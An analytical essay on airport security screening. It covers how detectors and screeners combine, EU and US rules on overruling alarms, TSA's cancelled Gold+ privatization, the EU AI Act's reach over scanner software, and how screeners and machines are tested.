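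The 2007 committee also expected searchers to find more of the real threats if fewer of their bags were harmless, but that benefit is doubtful for explosives. At one threat per million bags, about one in 222,000 alarms from the EDS in the example is correct. If a second machine confirmed 95% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, about one in 47,000 of the confirmed alarms would be correct, and a searcher would still almost never find a bomb. The second machine is more certain to save work, because staff would open 40 of every 1,000 harmless bags instead of the 200 they would open if every EDS alarm led to a search.

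A test that is good at raising alarms may be poor at clearing them. The National Research Council gave trace detection as an example, because nobody had measured how often a swab fails to pick up residue from a bag that contains explosives. Suppose a trace test has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 70, but a negative result only cuts them to about 30% of what they were. If the errors are independent, a suitcase that set off the EDS and then passed the trace test would be about 11 times as likely to contain a bomb as one that never set off the EDS. A procedure can refuse a bag because of a trace alarm, but it should require more than a negative trace test to release one.

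For checked bags, the consolidated EU regulation (European Commission, 2023) allows hand searches, X-ray machines, explosive detection systems (EDS), trace detectors and dogs, alone or in combination. As with cabin bags, if an item is too dense for the screener to analyse the bag's contents, the bag must go through another means of screening.

### The European rule on combined equipment

The same regulation sets a general condition for combining machines, which is that each must meet the required standards "both used separately and combined as a system". The Commission's amendment of February 2026 left this clause unchanged.

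Passing separately does not guarantee passing together. Imagine a standard that requires a hit rate of at least 75% and a false alarm rate of at most 12%. (The real limits are not public.) Detector A passes with 80% and 10%, and a new detector, C, passes with 78% and 8%. If their errors are independent, the pair fails under either rule:

| Rule for A and C | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Result |
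|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 96% | 17% | Too many false alarms |
| All | 62% | 0.8% | Too few threats found |

Under the "all" rule, lowering both thresholds until each detector finds 90% of threats would solve the problem. The pair would then find 81% of threats and flag about 4% of harmless bags. But at those settings each machine alone would flag nearly 20% of harmless bags and fail the separate test. Taken literally, the clause could therefore exclude a good combination. It could also exclude a detector that is weak alone but finds threats the main scanner misses.

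There are still good reasons to test each machine separately. If one breaks down, the other continues to meet the standard, and a manufacturer cannot use a strong scanner to get a poor one approved. For a sensor designed only as a supplement, however, a standard written for that role would make more sense than the full requirements for a stand-alone machine.

Approval also applies to a particular configuration. The European Commission requires airports to install approved equipment with the hardware and software versions listed in an EU database, which also records the detection algorithm and, if necessary, the version of the concept of operations. In the European Civil Aviation Conference's list of APID products (ECAC, 2026), the January entry for SeeTrue's software names one version of the algorithm, two scanner models, three types of tray identified by part number, and one concept of operations.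 Open formats may make it easy to connect a new algorithm, but the airport cannot assume that the existing approval covers it.

When an airport replaces one stage of a baggage system, the old and new equipment may have to meet different standards. Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment, EDS equipment installed from September 2022 to August 2027 must meet at least standard 3.1, and equipment installed later must meet standard 3.2. An airport that adds a scanner in late 2027 should therefore have the combined system tested as well as the new machine.

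The clause on combined equipment covers machines, but under other parts of the rules, people can be part of a detector. The European Commission requires a dog handler to pass a theory exam and the dog to pass an odour recognition test. The two then need approval as a team. Britain's retained version of the Commission's regulation treats a person who reviews body-scanner images as "an integral part of the detection system". A screener who clears EDS alarms on screen affects the final hit rate just as directly.

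## Who may overrule whom

When explosives software, a screener and a searcher disagree about a bag, one of them makes the final decision. Published law and official reports largely establish which one at airports in the European Union and the United States. In the table, a dash means that these sources name no decision-maker, and an asterisk marks a decision that also depends on confidential rules.

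| Decision | Who may make it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a cabin bag (EU)* | A screener, or explosives and APID software together when neither alarms | Nobody has to look again |
| Stop a cabin bag (EU)* | Software, by raising an alarm, or a screener who is in doubt | The screener, for an APID alarm; an explosives alarm normally needs a second screening method |
| Dismiss an explosives alarm from the image (EU cabin bags)* | A screener, on some older equipment only | — |
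| Clear a checked suitcase after an alarm (three-level system) | The Level 2 screener, then search staff, then the bomb disposal team | No later stage sees a cleared bag |
| Raise a passenger's screening level (US)* | An officer with a belief that the officer can explain | A supervisor |
| Refuse entry (EU)* | A screener who is still in doubt | The screener, after rescreening |
| Refuse entry or boarding (US)* | Secure Flight; screeners, if someone has not completed the procedure; airlines, if a passenger refuses a search | Secure Flight, for its own refusals, on corrected details |
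| Call the police (US) | Document checkers and control-room staff | — |
| Close a checkpoint | TSA, at Newark in 2010 | — |
| Change an alarm threshold (EU)* | Authorised persons, for metal detectors; the manufacturer, with a new approval, for scanner software | — |

Outsiders cannot read all the rules on screening cabin baggage. The European Commission's 2023 amendment makes this screening subject to "additional provisions" in Decision C(2015) 8005, which the Commission does not publish. Those provisions could narrow or widen a power to overrule that seems settled in the public text.

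Each airport has to use its own procedures to fill the gaps marked by dashes. The rule for closing a checkpoint is the most urgent, because a delay lets people who may be dangerous mix with everyone else. It should name the post that can stop screening, a deputy for absences, and the post that can restart it.

### More people can add a check than remove one

Individual screeners at the security lane have wide powers to add scrutiny. In the EU, they can reject or rescreen any bag they are unsure about and can ask a passenger to take off more clothing. In the US, an officer can send a PreCheck member to a standard lane.

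Screeners have much less power to remove scrutiny than to add it. EU screeners can dismiss an alarm from automated prohibited item detection (APID) after checking the image, and US screeners have some choice about how to resolve a body-scanner alarm. But EU screeners must use another screening method to resolve an explosives alarm from a new scanner. In the US, only a new result from Secure Flight, the passenger prescreening program, can lower the screening level of a passenger selected for extra screening.

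There are two exceptions to the pattern that individuals who deal with passengers can add scrutiny more easily than they can remove it. In the 2014 PreCheck case, an officer wanted to add scrutiny and a supervisor said no. The agencies that write these individuals' instructions can also remove scrutiny from whole groups at once, as TSA did with PreCheck and Managed Inclusion, so the imbalance is much smaller for agencies.

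A procedure that lets anyone add a check and nobody remove one is an "any" rule with people as the detectors. Suppose four people deal with each passenger, and each sends 2% of harmless passengers to a search for unrelated reasons. Together they send 7.8%. With 1,000 passengers an hour and three minutes per search, that is almost four screeners' work. (These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.)

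The case for accepting this cost is that a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. How far that argument reaches depends on the reason for the search. Let R be how many times worse a missed bomb is than a needless search, and p the share of passengers or bags with a bomb. If a search always finds the bomb, it is worthwhile when

how many times as common the reason is among threats as among harmless cases > 1 / (R × p).

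If R is one million and p is one in a million, the right-hand side is 1, so even a random search breaks even and almost any reason is enough to justify one. If R is 200,000 with the same p, the reason must be at least five times as common among threats as among non-threats. The next table applies this stricter threshold to the hypothetical detectors from earlier sections.

| Reason for the search | Times as common among threats | Worthwhile if R is 200,000? |
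|---|---|---|
| Explosives alarm on a bag | 10.7 | Yes |
| Body-scanner alarm, most passengers | 9.5 | Yes |
| Body-scanner alarm, passenger in a turban | 1.2 | No |
| Random choice | 1 | No |

The calculation leaves out deterrence, but it shows that one-way authority is easier to defend for strong evidence than for weak evidence, such as an officer's hunch based on a list of unvalidated signs.

Searches made for weak reasons also cause problems besides longer queues. Searchers who find nothing all day may become less careful, and the same people tend to be searched every time they fly. If nobody at the airport can cancel a search when there is an obvious innocent explanation, those people have to seek a remedy from a central office, if one exists.

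The sensible compromise is to make the power to overrule depend on the evidence. Screeners should remain unable to dismiss explosives alarms, but a supervisor could be allowed to cancel a search based only on an officer's impression, provided that the supervisor records the reason and an auditor reads a sample of the records.

Designers can also choose whether a combined system favours rejection or clearance. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, propose two ways to combine the verdicts of a person and a machine. They recommend a "Reject-priority" strategy for sites with strict safety requirements and a "Clear-priority" strategy for sites with heavy traffic. A busy airport has both, so this advice doesn't settle which to use there. An airport could favour rejection for explosives and clearance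 for small pocket knives.

### Software that removes scrutiny

In lanes where screeners see only the images of bags that set off an alarm, software clears most bags without anyone looking at them. But a screener is not allowed to clear an explosives alarm from the image, even when sure that a block of cheese caused it.

One justification for this difference is that a certifier can measure the hit rate of one version of the software on thousands of test bags, and every copy should then perform alike, whereas screeners vary widely. But this uniformity also means that a weakness in the software affects every lane that uses it, while a careless screener affects one lane for part of a shift.

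Screeners do not see the images that the software clears, so the check on its decisions has to come from the people who approve and test the software.

### Decisions made before anyone reaches the lane

Regulators decide what a machine must detect. Under the Commission's rules, an EDS must alarm on "specified and higher individual quantities" of explosive or chemical material, but the public text does not state those quantities. The attachment that should contain the performance requirements for APID software has only one sentence, which refers to the confidential Decision. Secrecy keeps the limits from attackers but also prevents passengers and independent researchers from judging whether a standard is too lax or causes too many searches.

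Manufacturers shape how people use the machine. The European Commission's 2015 regulation requires them to supply a concept of operations, which airports must follow when using the equipment. Airports must also follow the manufacturer's requirements for positioning, installation and maintenance. For example, passengers must take off their coats for separate screening unless the equipment's concept of operations allows coats to stay on.

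The concept of operations therefore works like a rule, although the manufacturer writes the first version and benefits if the procedure looks quick and needs few staff. The authority that evaluates the equipment should ask who acts on each alarm and how much time they have, as well as whether the scanner detects the test items.

Screeners cannot adjust the sensitivity of metal detectors, even hand-held ones, because only authorised persons may have access to the settings. Walk-through detectors ordered since January 2007 must also be able to signal at random for a chosen percentage of people who did not set them off. The person who chooses that percentage therefore decides how many extra people the screeners stop.

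Certification restricts changes to software in the same way. Because an EU approval covers a particular version of the algorithm, a vendor can't change what a lane flags with an overnight update. If an update raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%, it would add 20 searches for every 1,000 harmless bags, which would take a searcher an hour. Certification also delays updates that would correct a known weakness.

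Regulators also decide who may be a screener. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* requires national authorities, or bodies acting for them, to certify and recertify security staff. Screeners who read X-ray or EDS images must pass a standardised image test whenever they are certified or recertified. Since January 2026, a training institute that certifies staff for an authority has had to be fully independent of the staff's employers and instructors. Staff who do not complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their security entitlements.

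The same regulation also changed which outside airports the EU recognises as having equivalent security. Passengers who arrive from a recognised airport and change planes do not need another screening. In 2025 the Commission removed Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport from its lists for aircraft and for passengers with cabin baggage, because the airport no longer met the criteria. Such a decision can add a check for thousands of people. Screeners took no part in this one and could not make exceptions to it.

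Even earlier, whoever selects the images that developers use to build the software helps determine which objects it learns to recognise and which harmless items it learns to ignore. The US Department of Homeland Security paid the company Cignal to create 250 synthetic X-ray images resembling those from TSA's scanners, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. Scanner manufacturers and outside developers can request the images, though a set this small will probably have little effect alone.

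### What a "final decision" controls

A vendor's claim that the screener makes the final decision on every alarm can be true even when the screener has little control over the result. One way to measure that control is to compare the worst possible screener with the best. The table assumes that the software alarms on 80 of 100 threats and that the secondary search never fails. The worst screener never chooses to stop anything, and the best recognises every threat in every image.

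| Images viewed | What happens to alarms | Threats found with the worst screener | Threats found with the best screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Screener may dismiss them | 0 | 100 |
| All | Every alarm leads to a search | 80 | 100 |
| Only those with alarms | Screener may dismiss them | 0 | 80 |
| Only those with alarms | Every alarm leads to a search | 80 | 80 |

If screeners view every image and must search every bag the software flags, they can only improve on the software's detection of threats. In a lane where they see only the flagged images and may dismiss the alarms, they can't find threats the software missed and may let through ones it caught, so they help only by sparing harmless bags a search. A brochure would still be more likely to describe this second lane as one where a person has the final say.

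An investigator's report on a missed threat should state what the screener could have seen and what the procedure allowed the screener to do about it, not only who made the last recorded decision.

### Three tests of real human authority

A person has real authority over a machine's result only if they have enough information and time to judge it and can reverse it without being punished for a reasonable decision. These tests can be applied to two lanes that EU rules permit. The older lane has an EDS installed before July 2023 and no APID software. The newer lane has both EDS and APID software and shows screeners only the images with alarms. Each lane handles 240 bags an hour.

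| Test | Older lane | Newer lane |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Every image, with a frame around anything that may be explosive | Images of about 15% of harmless bags, and nothing on the rest |
| Time | 15 seconds per bag | 100 seconds per image with one screener per lane, or 17 seconds with one screener for six lanes |
| Power to reverse | May stop any bag, and may dismiss an explosives alarm if the item's identity is clear | May dismiss an APID alarm, but not an explosives alarm |

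Screeners in the older lane have enough information to judge guns and knives but lack it for many explosives alarms, because they judge shapes better than substances. A screener who is allowed to dismiss an explosives alarm therefore often doesn't know enough to make that decision.

In the newer lane, the screener has real authority over APID alarms but almost none over anything else. The screener has more time to decide than in the older lane, but if the airport pools images so that each screener covers six lanes, that time falls to about what the older lane allows. A buyer should therefore ask how many lanes each screener will cover before accepting a claim that automation gives people more time to think.

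The employer, not the equipment in either lane, determines whether a screener can use these powers without penalty. Supervisors see needless searches but rarely learn of misses. If managers question the people who stop the most bags and leave the fastest screeners alone, screeners will learn that missing a threat is safer for their careers than searching a bag needlessly.

EU certification could make this pressure worse. For recertification, national authorities may accept an evaluation of a screener's performance at work instead of a practical test. This evaluation is the only part of the process that the employer may carry out without acting for the authority. An employer that rewards speed in the evaluation could put cautious screeners' certification at risk. Authorities should require employers to exclude the number of harmless bags a screener stops from the evaluation, unless the rate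 is far outside the normal range for the same lane.

Readers can use these tests to check whether a claim of human control is accurate, but not whether more human control would make the lane safer. For example, removing the screener's power to dismiss explosives alarms reduces human authority but, according to the experimental evidence, increases the number of bombs found.

### Gold+ and the division of responsibility

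Authority is also divided between organisations. At 20 US airports, private contractors employ the screeners under TSA's Screening Partnership Program, which began in 2004. TSA owns the equipment and sets the procedures. According to CBS News' *Atlanta airport officials recommend keeping TSA screeners after privatization study*, TSA also selects and pays the contractors. An airport that is unhappy with its contractor therefore cannot hire another on its own.

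San Francisco's airport shows how much power TSA holds, because TSA chose its screening contractor. It awarded the contract to VMD Corp., ending 24 years of work by Covenant Aviation Security. Covenant protested, and GAO rejected the protest in February 2026. AviationPros' *SFO to Transition Security Screening Contract to VMD Corp* (2026) reports that VMD was due to take over on December 1. The airport's own policy required VMD to keep the existing staff for a 90-day trial.

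In May 2026, TSA proposed a larger role for contractors in a programme called Gold+. Contractors would have employed the screeners and bought, installed, maintained and replaced the scanners, according to HSToday's *TSA Moves to Formalize Gold+ Privatization Program With Pre-Solicitation, Industry Day* (2026). TSA would have set the standards, certified equipment and procedures, and carried out inspections and audits. Bidders had to write a concept of operations for each airport, explaining how staff, technology and processes would work together, according to *TSA Announces Gold+, An Effort to Modernize Aviation Security at Select Airports* (2026) from AAAE, an association of airport executives.

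TSA would thus have gone from operator and regulator to regulator only. The contracts could have been worth up to $12.9 billion over ten years (GovConWire, *TSA Seeks Offers for Potential $13B TSA Gold+ Airport Screening IDIQ*, 2026). But TSA cancelled Gold+ on August 24, before any airport had switched (Vasile, *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’*, 2026). Tampa, one of the airports that had opted in, had withdrawn a few hours earlier. The programme's design is therefore still useful to examine, although it produced no results.

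The table compares who would have controlled the likely causes of a missed threat.

| Cause | Existing contractor airports | Gold+ as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| The software raised no alarm | TSA chose and certified the machine | The contractor chose it and TSA certified it |
| The machine had deteriorated | TSA owns the machine | The contractor maintained it |
| A screener overlooked the item | The contractor's employee, under TSA procedures | The contractor's employee, under procedures TSA certified |
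| Too few people were on duty | The contractor supplies the staff | The contractor, with no staffing ratio set by TSA |

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union that represents about 47,000 TSA officers, objected most strongly to contractors controlling both the screening and the machines. It also objected to secrecy and to risks to pay, safety and accountability. Chris Finlay, who leads the union's Tampa branch, argued that companies would cut staff costs to raise profits, according to Common Dreams' *Trump's TSA Sued Over 'Insane Proposal' to Privatize Airport Screening*.

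The way TSA designed the contracts supports the profit argument. According to Reason's *Airports Are Opting for Private Security Over the TSA* (2026), a bidder's price could not exceed what federal screening would cost, and TSA would not have required particular staffing levels. At a checkpoint with 1,000 bags an hour, cutting the search rate by one percentage point saves half an hour of work every hour, or a full eight-hour shift over a 16-hour day. A contractor could achieve that saving with a better scanner or by encouraging screeners to dismiss alarms. Certification would limit which scanners it could choose, but only audits and covert tests would reveal whether it was pressing screeners to dismiss alarms.

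The bonuses could have increased that pressure. TSA planned to pay contractors extra for meeting certain targets and to watch their performance on live dashboards. Such a dashboard would update queue times every minute but show a missed threat only when a tester had planted it. A safer contract would withhold speed bonuses for any period in which the contractor failed its detection tests.

The union's comparison with screening before September 11, 2001 is weaker. Private companies did the work then too, but Gold+ contractors would have had to meet TSA's requirements for training and background checks. The charge of secrecy is only partly fair, because TSA published draft terms in May and invited comments. However, AFGE had to sue for other records about how the agency developed the programme.

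There is also an argument for separating the regulator from the operator. For years, TSA did not measure how well its installed body scanners detected threats, even though it was responsible for both the machines and the rules. An agency that only regulates has less reason to avoid embarrassing findings. If one company were in charge of staff, machines and maintenance, fewer parties could blame each other after a failure.

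That benefit depends on who holds the records of alarms, dismissals and faults. A contractor that ran everything would also have kept most of those records. Removing that contractor would have been harder than replacing Covenant in San Francisco, because the next company would have needed scanners as well as staff. Any similar contract should give TSA direct access to the raw machine records and the right to take over the equipment.

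These issues will remain after Gold+ ends. TSA says an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program will replace it, but Vasile found no explanation of what that means. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would also move the smallest airports into the existing programme, which AFGE says would raise the number of participants to about 220. Atlanta's airport officials, however, advised keeping federal screeners, partly because no airport with as many passengers had ever switched to private ones.

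### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to disregard or reverse its output. This requirement does not apply directly to software that clears bags at an airport.

The EU's AI Act lists Regulation 300/2008, the EU's main aviation security law, in Section B of its first annex (European Union). Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by that section. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote this provision but kept the approach. The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

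The Act instead affects scanners through the Commission's rules. The European Union's *Article 102* (2024), in force since the same day, requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that contains AI. The Commission's amendment of February 2026 came earlier, so scanner software still follows aviation rules written before this duty applied.

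Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. Buyers could easily misread this deadline, because it does not by itself bring the Act's full requirements to an EDS or to APID software. They should watch for changes to the aviation security regulation.

When the Commission applies the human oversight requirement, it will have to decide what the power to reverse the software's decisions means at a checkpoint. Letting screeners dismiss any alarm would undo the rule that explosives alarms need a second screening method. The Commission could serve the requirement's purpose better by letting screeners stop bags that the software has cleared, for example by showing them images of a random sample of those bags.

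Face recognition falls under a different part of the Act, where its classification depends mainly on how it is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. One-to-one matching of a passenger with a passport photo is therefore outside that category. It is less clear whether the category covers searching a gallery for a passenger who has stepped up to a camera, because the Act uses "remote" for identifying people without their active involvement. Using cameras to search a terminal for a wanted person is plainly remote identification. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using such systems live in public places, with narrow exceptions.

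From December 2, 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply to remote identification that remains legal. At least two competent people will then have to confirm a match separately before the operator may act on it, for example by stopping a passenger whose face was picked out of a crowd. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing and border control. At the bag scanner, one alarm from the software is enough to start a search.

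## Testing the people and machines together

Written rules set out who may dismiss an alarm, but only tests can establish how many threats a lane finds under those rules. Authorities mostly test the parts separately. A laboratory approves the scanner and its software, and an examiner certifies the screener, so both can pass even if they work badly together.

### What two certificates leave out

Laboratory approval measures only H, the software's hit rate, in the earlier formula for software and screener, H × c + (1 − H) × u. An image test that screeners take without the software measures neither c, the share of true alarms that the screener sends to search, nor u, the share of the software's misses that the screener finds.

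Suppose the software finds 80% of threats, and a screener finds 75% in an image test. (Figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless the text names their origin.) The result in the lane could still vary widely:

| How the screener responds to the software | c | u | Threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides as in the image test, with or without an alarm | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Upholds most alarms and finds half of the software's misses | 95% | 50% | 86% |
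| Dismisses many alarms and finds few of the software's misses | 50% | 20% | 44% |

The worst case is realistic. In a 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues measured c at 46% and u at 18% for harder images. To measure these values for its own staff, an airport has to test them on images with the software's alarms and misses, under the procedure they will use at work.

### From the laboratory to the lane

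A full test plan has seven steps, each of which covers something that the earlier ones cannot.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory approval | Hit and false alarm rates of one configuration on the laboratory's bags | Rates on local luggage |
| Site acceptance | Whether the installed machine works, and how often it alarms on local luggage | Later decline |
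| Routine equipment checks | Whether the machine still detects test items | What screeners do with its alarms |
| Screener certification | Knowledge, practical skills and image reading | Behaviour on an ordinary shift |
| Threat image projection | The share of projected threats that screeners stop during live work | The scanner, the search and false alarms |
| Covert tests | Whether the whole lane finds a test item | Precise rates, because the tests are few |
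| Review of results | Where threats get through and what to change | Anything nobody recorded |

A laboratory is the right place to measure detection of real explosives, because an airport can't safely send them through a busy lane. But the luggage, lighting, staff and queues are different at an airport, so testing has to continue there.

Since May 2025, the European Commission has required a site acceptance test for every piece of security equipment that an airport installs, followed by routine tests. The public rule does not set a number of test items. An airport can measure the false alarm rate quickly using ordinary bags. If the software alarms on 10% of 1,000 bags, the margin of error is about two percentage points, and a lane handling 240 bags an hour can screen 1,000 in just over four hours. Measuring the hit rate takes more work because testers have to plant items, and even with 300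 of them, an 80% hit rate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Routine tests must take place regardless of regular maintenance, and often enough to reveal a malfunction or loss of detection capability reasonably quickly. If an airport tested a scanner only at quarterly services, a fault that began at a random time would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average. A daily test would cut that to about half a day.

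The choice of test item matters as much as how often staff test the scanner. An item that a working scanner always detects will reveal a complete breakdown, but a scanner that has lost some sensitivity may still detect it. Tests should include some items close to the limit of what the scanner can detect, and staff should track the results over weeks, because one miss on a hard item is weak evidence of a fault.

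Since 1 January 2026, new EU screeners have had to pass a practical test and either a theory test or a panel interview, in addition to the standardised image test. The test images must vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. A certified instructor may run the practical test if the national authority approves its content, evaluates the results and checks the quality of the testing.

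These provisions do not require the test images to include software alarms. An authority could close much of the gap by adding alarms, including false alarms and miscues, and leaving some threats unmarked. It could then report c and u for each group of candidates alongside the pass rate.

For checked baggage, TSA's annual proficiency review comes closer to testing people and machines together. According to GAO, one component assesses whether officers can follow an alarm resolution flow chart and decide whether a bag contains a threat. However, pass rates may have changed because of how the review was run, even if officers' skill stayed the same. First-attempt pass rates dipped in 2010, when TSA staff replaced an outside contractor as examiners and, officials said, scored less flexibly. They rose in 2015, when TSA spread the exam over the year and allowed practice runs before the scored attempt.

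### Why people miss rare threats

Certification tests contain far more threats than real work does, and people search differently when threats are rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the comparison with realistic X-ray images of luggage. The miss rate was 20% when half of the bags held a target and 46% when 2% did.

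Volunteers lack a screener's training, so Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new TSA officers during their final evaluation after training. Each officer took part in one of two experiments and searched five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat, and officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held a threat, and officers learned whether each answer was right. Threats were rare again in the fifth. Even after training, the officers detected threats better when threats were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three. Officers with years of experience may perform differently.

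The evidence suggests that people miss more threats mainly because they raise their threshold for saying "threat", which psychologists call the criterion, rather than because they lose sensitivity. In another experiment by Wolfe's group, 12 people searched for guns and knives that were present in either 50% or 98% of the bags. At the higher rate, misses fell from 15% to 2%, but false alarms rose from 18% to 58%. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, hardly changed, at 1.95 and 1.85, which suggests that the volunteers had become much more willing to report a weapon but no better at recognising one.

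In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people shifted their criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target". Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

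The direction of this shift is better established than its size. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the average may be too high, and few experiments used targets rarer than 1%. Some studies did find a change in sensitivity, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2013 screener study as one of them. Screeners may therefore lose some ability to detect targets as well as some willingness to report them.

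People may also give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare.

An examiner can partly correct for the shift. Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 professional screeners to decide normally on some images and to stop bags more readily on others. The screeners' d′ fell when they stopped more bags, even though they had not become less able. A measure that allows the evidence to vary more for dangerous bags than for harmless ones stayed constant:

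dₐ = √(2 / (1 + k²)) × [z(hit rate) − k × z(false alarm rate)],

where k is the standard deviation of the evidence for harmless bags divided by that for dangerous ones. A second experiment, with 124 screeners, put k at about 0.5.

Suppose a screener takes a test in which half of the images contain a threat, and scores a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. At work, the same screener stops only 3% of harmless bags. If the screener's sensitivity, measured by dₐ, stays the same, the hit rate at work is about 63%, which is 17 percentage points lower than in the test. But d′ rises from 1.7 to 2.2, which would wrongly suggest that the screener is better at telling threats from harmless bags at work. A certificate should therefore record the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the share of test images that contained threats.

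The effect is hard to correct. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. An airport could try such a burst at the start of a shift, but it would have to measure how long the benefit lasts and how many extra searches the burst causes.

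### Threat image projection

Threat image projection spreads fake threats through screeners' normal work instead of presenting them all in a short period. Software selects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag, matching the colour and brightness to the materials that overlap. The screener decides as usual and then learns that the threat was fake. The system records a hit or a miss.

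Managers use the resulting hit rate to find screeners who need help. In the United States, local TSA directors must check results monthly and send anyone below a target to remedial training. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to the screen.

Projection has an advantage over a certification test because screeners work with real bags, real queues and few threats. But a projected threat exists only in the image, so it can't test whether the scanner would detect a real object or a searcher would find one. Screeners can also raise their hit rate by stopping more bags, many of them harmless. An airport should therefore record how many ordinary bags each screener stops, so that it can calculate dₐ.

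Projection may also improve detection of real threats by making threats seem less rare. Becker and colleagues tested this idea in experiments where students searched for letters. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either scattered or grouped, improved detection in the 250 ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

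The second experiment had two targets, a T and an O. Students improved most on the letter that appeared most often in the inserted trials and showed little sign of a benefit for a letter that never appeared in them. By analogy, a library dominated by guns may do little to help screeners detect bombs. Becker and colleagues leave open how far this applies to real weapons, which vary more and may share features that the two letters did not.

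Inserted threats were more effective when searchers received feedback on them, whereas Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target". Both findings can be true because feedback after every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, while feedback on an inserted threat reminds the searcher that threats occur.

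Having two people read each image is an alternative to projection. In medical screening, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over this double reading (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). A second reader would be expensive at a checkpoint, but an airport could use one for a small class of difficult images.

Screeners who can tell that a projected image is artificial may score well without being good at finding threats. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images from its single-view X-ray machines. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

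| Problem | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Threat seems to pass through another object, or lies at an implausible angle | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse | 26% |
| At least one of these | 34% |

The problems were more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that projection still serves its purpose but needs fewer such images.

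The airport's average hit rate was 88%. If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been about 82%. The unrealistic images could therefore have raised the average by at most about six points, and probably raised it by less, because the study did not show that screeners always catch an odd-looking image. An airport could check by comparing hit rates for the two kinds of image in its own records. The study predates wide use of CT at checkpoints, and three-dimensional images may create different problems.

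In 2016 GAO reported that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no projection data for fiscal year 2013. TSA had switched projection off on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. Other airports may have sent only part of their data. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, so it could not be sure that screeners with low scores were getting remedial training.

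TSA issued new procedures in October 2016 and began sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data. In one region with four such airports, TSA obtained the data from three and found that the fourth had too few passengers to produce any. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented.

GAO had also wanted TSA to look for national trends. In July 2017 TSA reported that projection was useful for keeping officers vigilant, but not for designing training, because the system inserts threats at random. GAO accepted this, but the reasoning is weak. Random insertion makes hit rates for different kinds of threat comparable, and trainers should know if officers across the country miss one kind far more often than the others.

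### Covert tests and how many are enough

Covert tests come closest to a real attack because the staff do not know they are being tested. In tests reported in 2015, TSA screeners missed banned items in more than 95% of cases, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*.

A covert test works only if staff don't recognise the tester. TSA's local programme ran about 6,500 tests a year, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers whom staff wouldn't recognise. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Officers performed worse in the contractor's tests, so the local pass rates had probably been too high. The gap narrowed during another six months of testing, which TSA attributed to better communication with the people who ran the local tests.

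The number of tests limits what even well-run testing can establish. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score still allows at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
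| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that misses one threat in 100 could still pass 300 tests in a row, and would do so in about one of every 20 such series. A single miss in 300 tests raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

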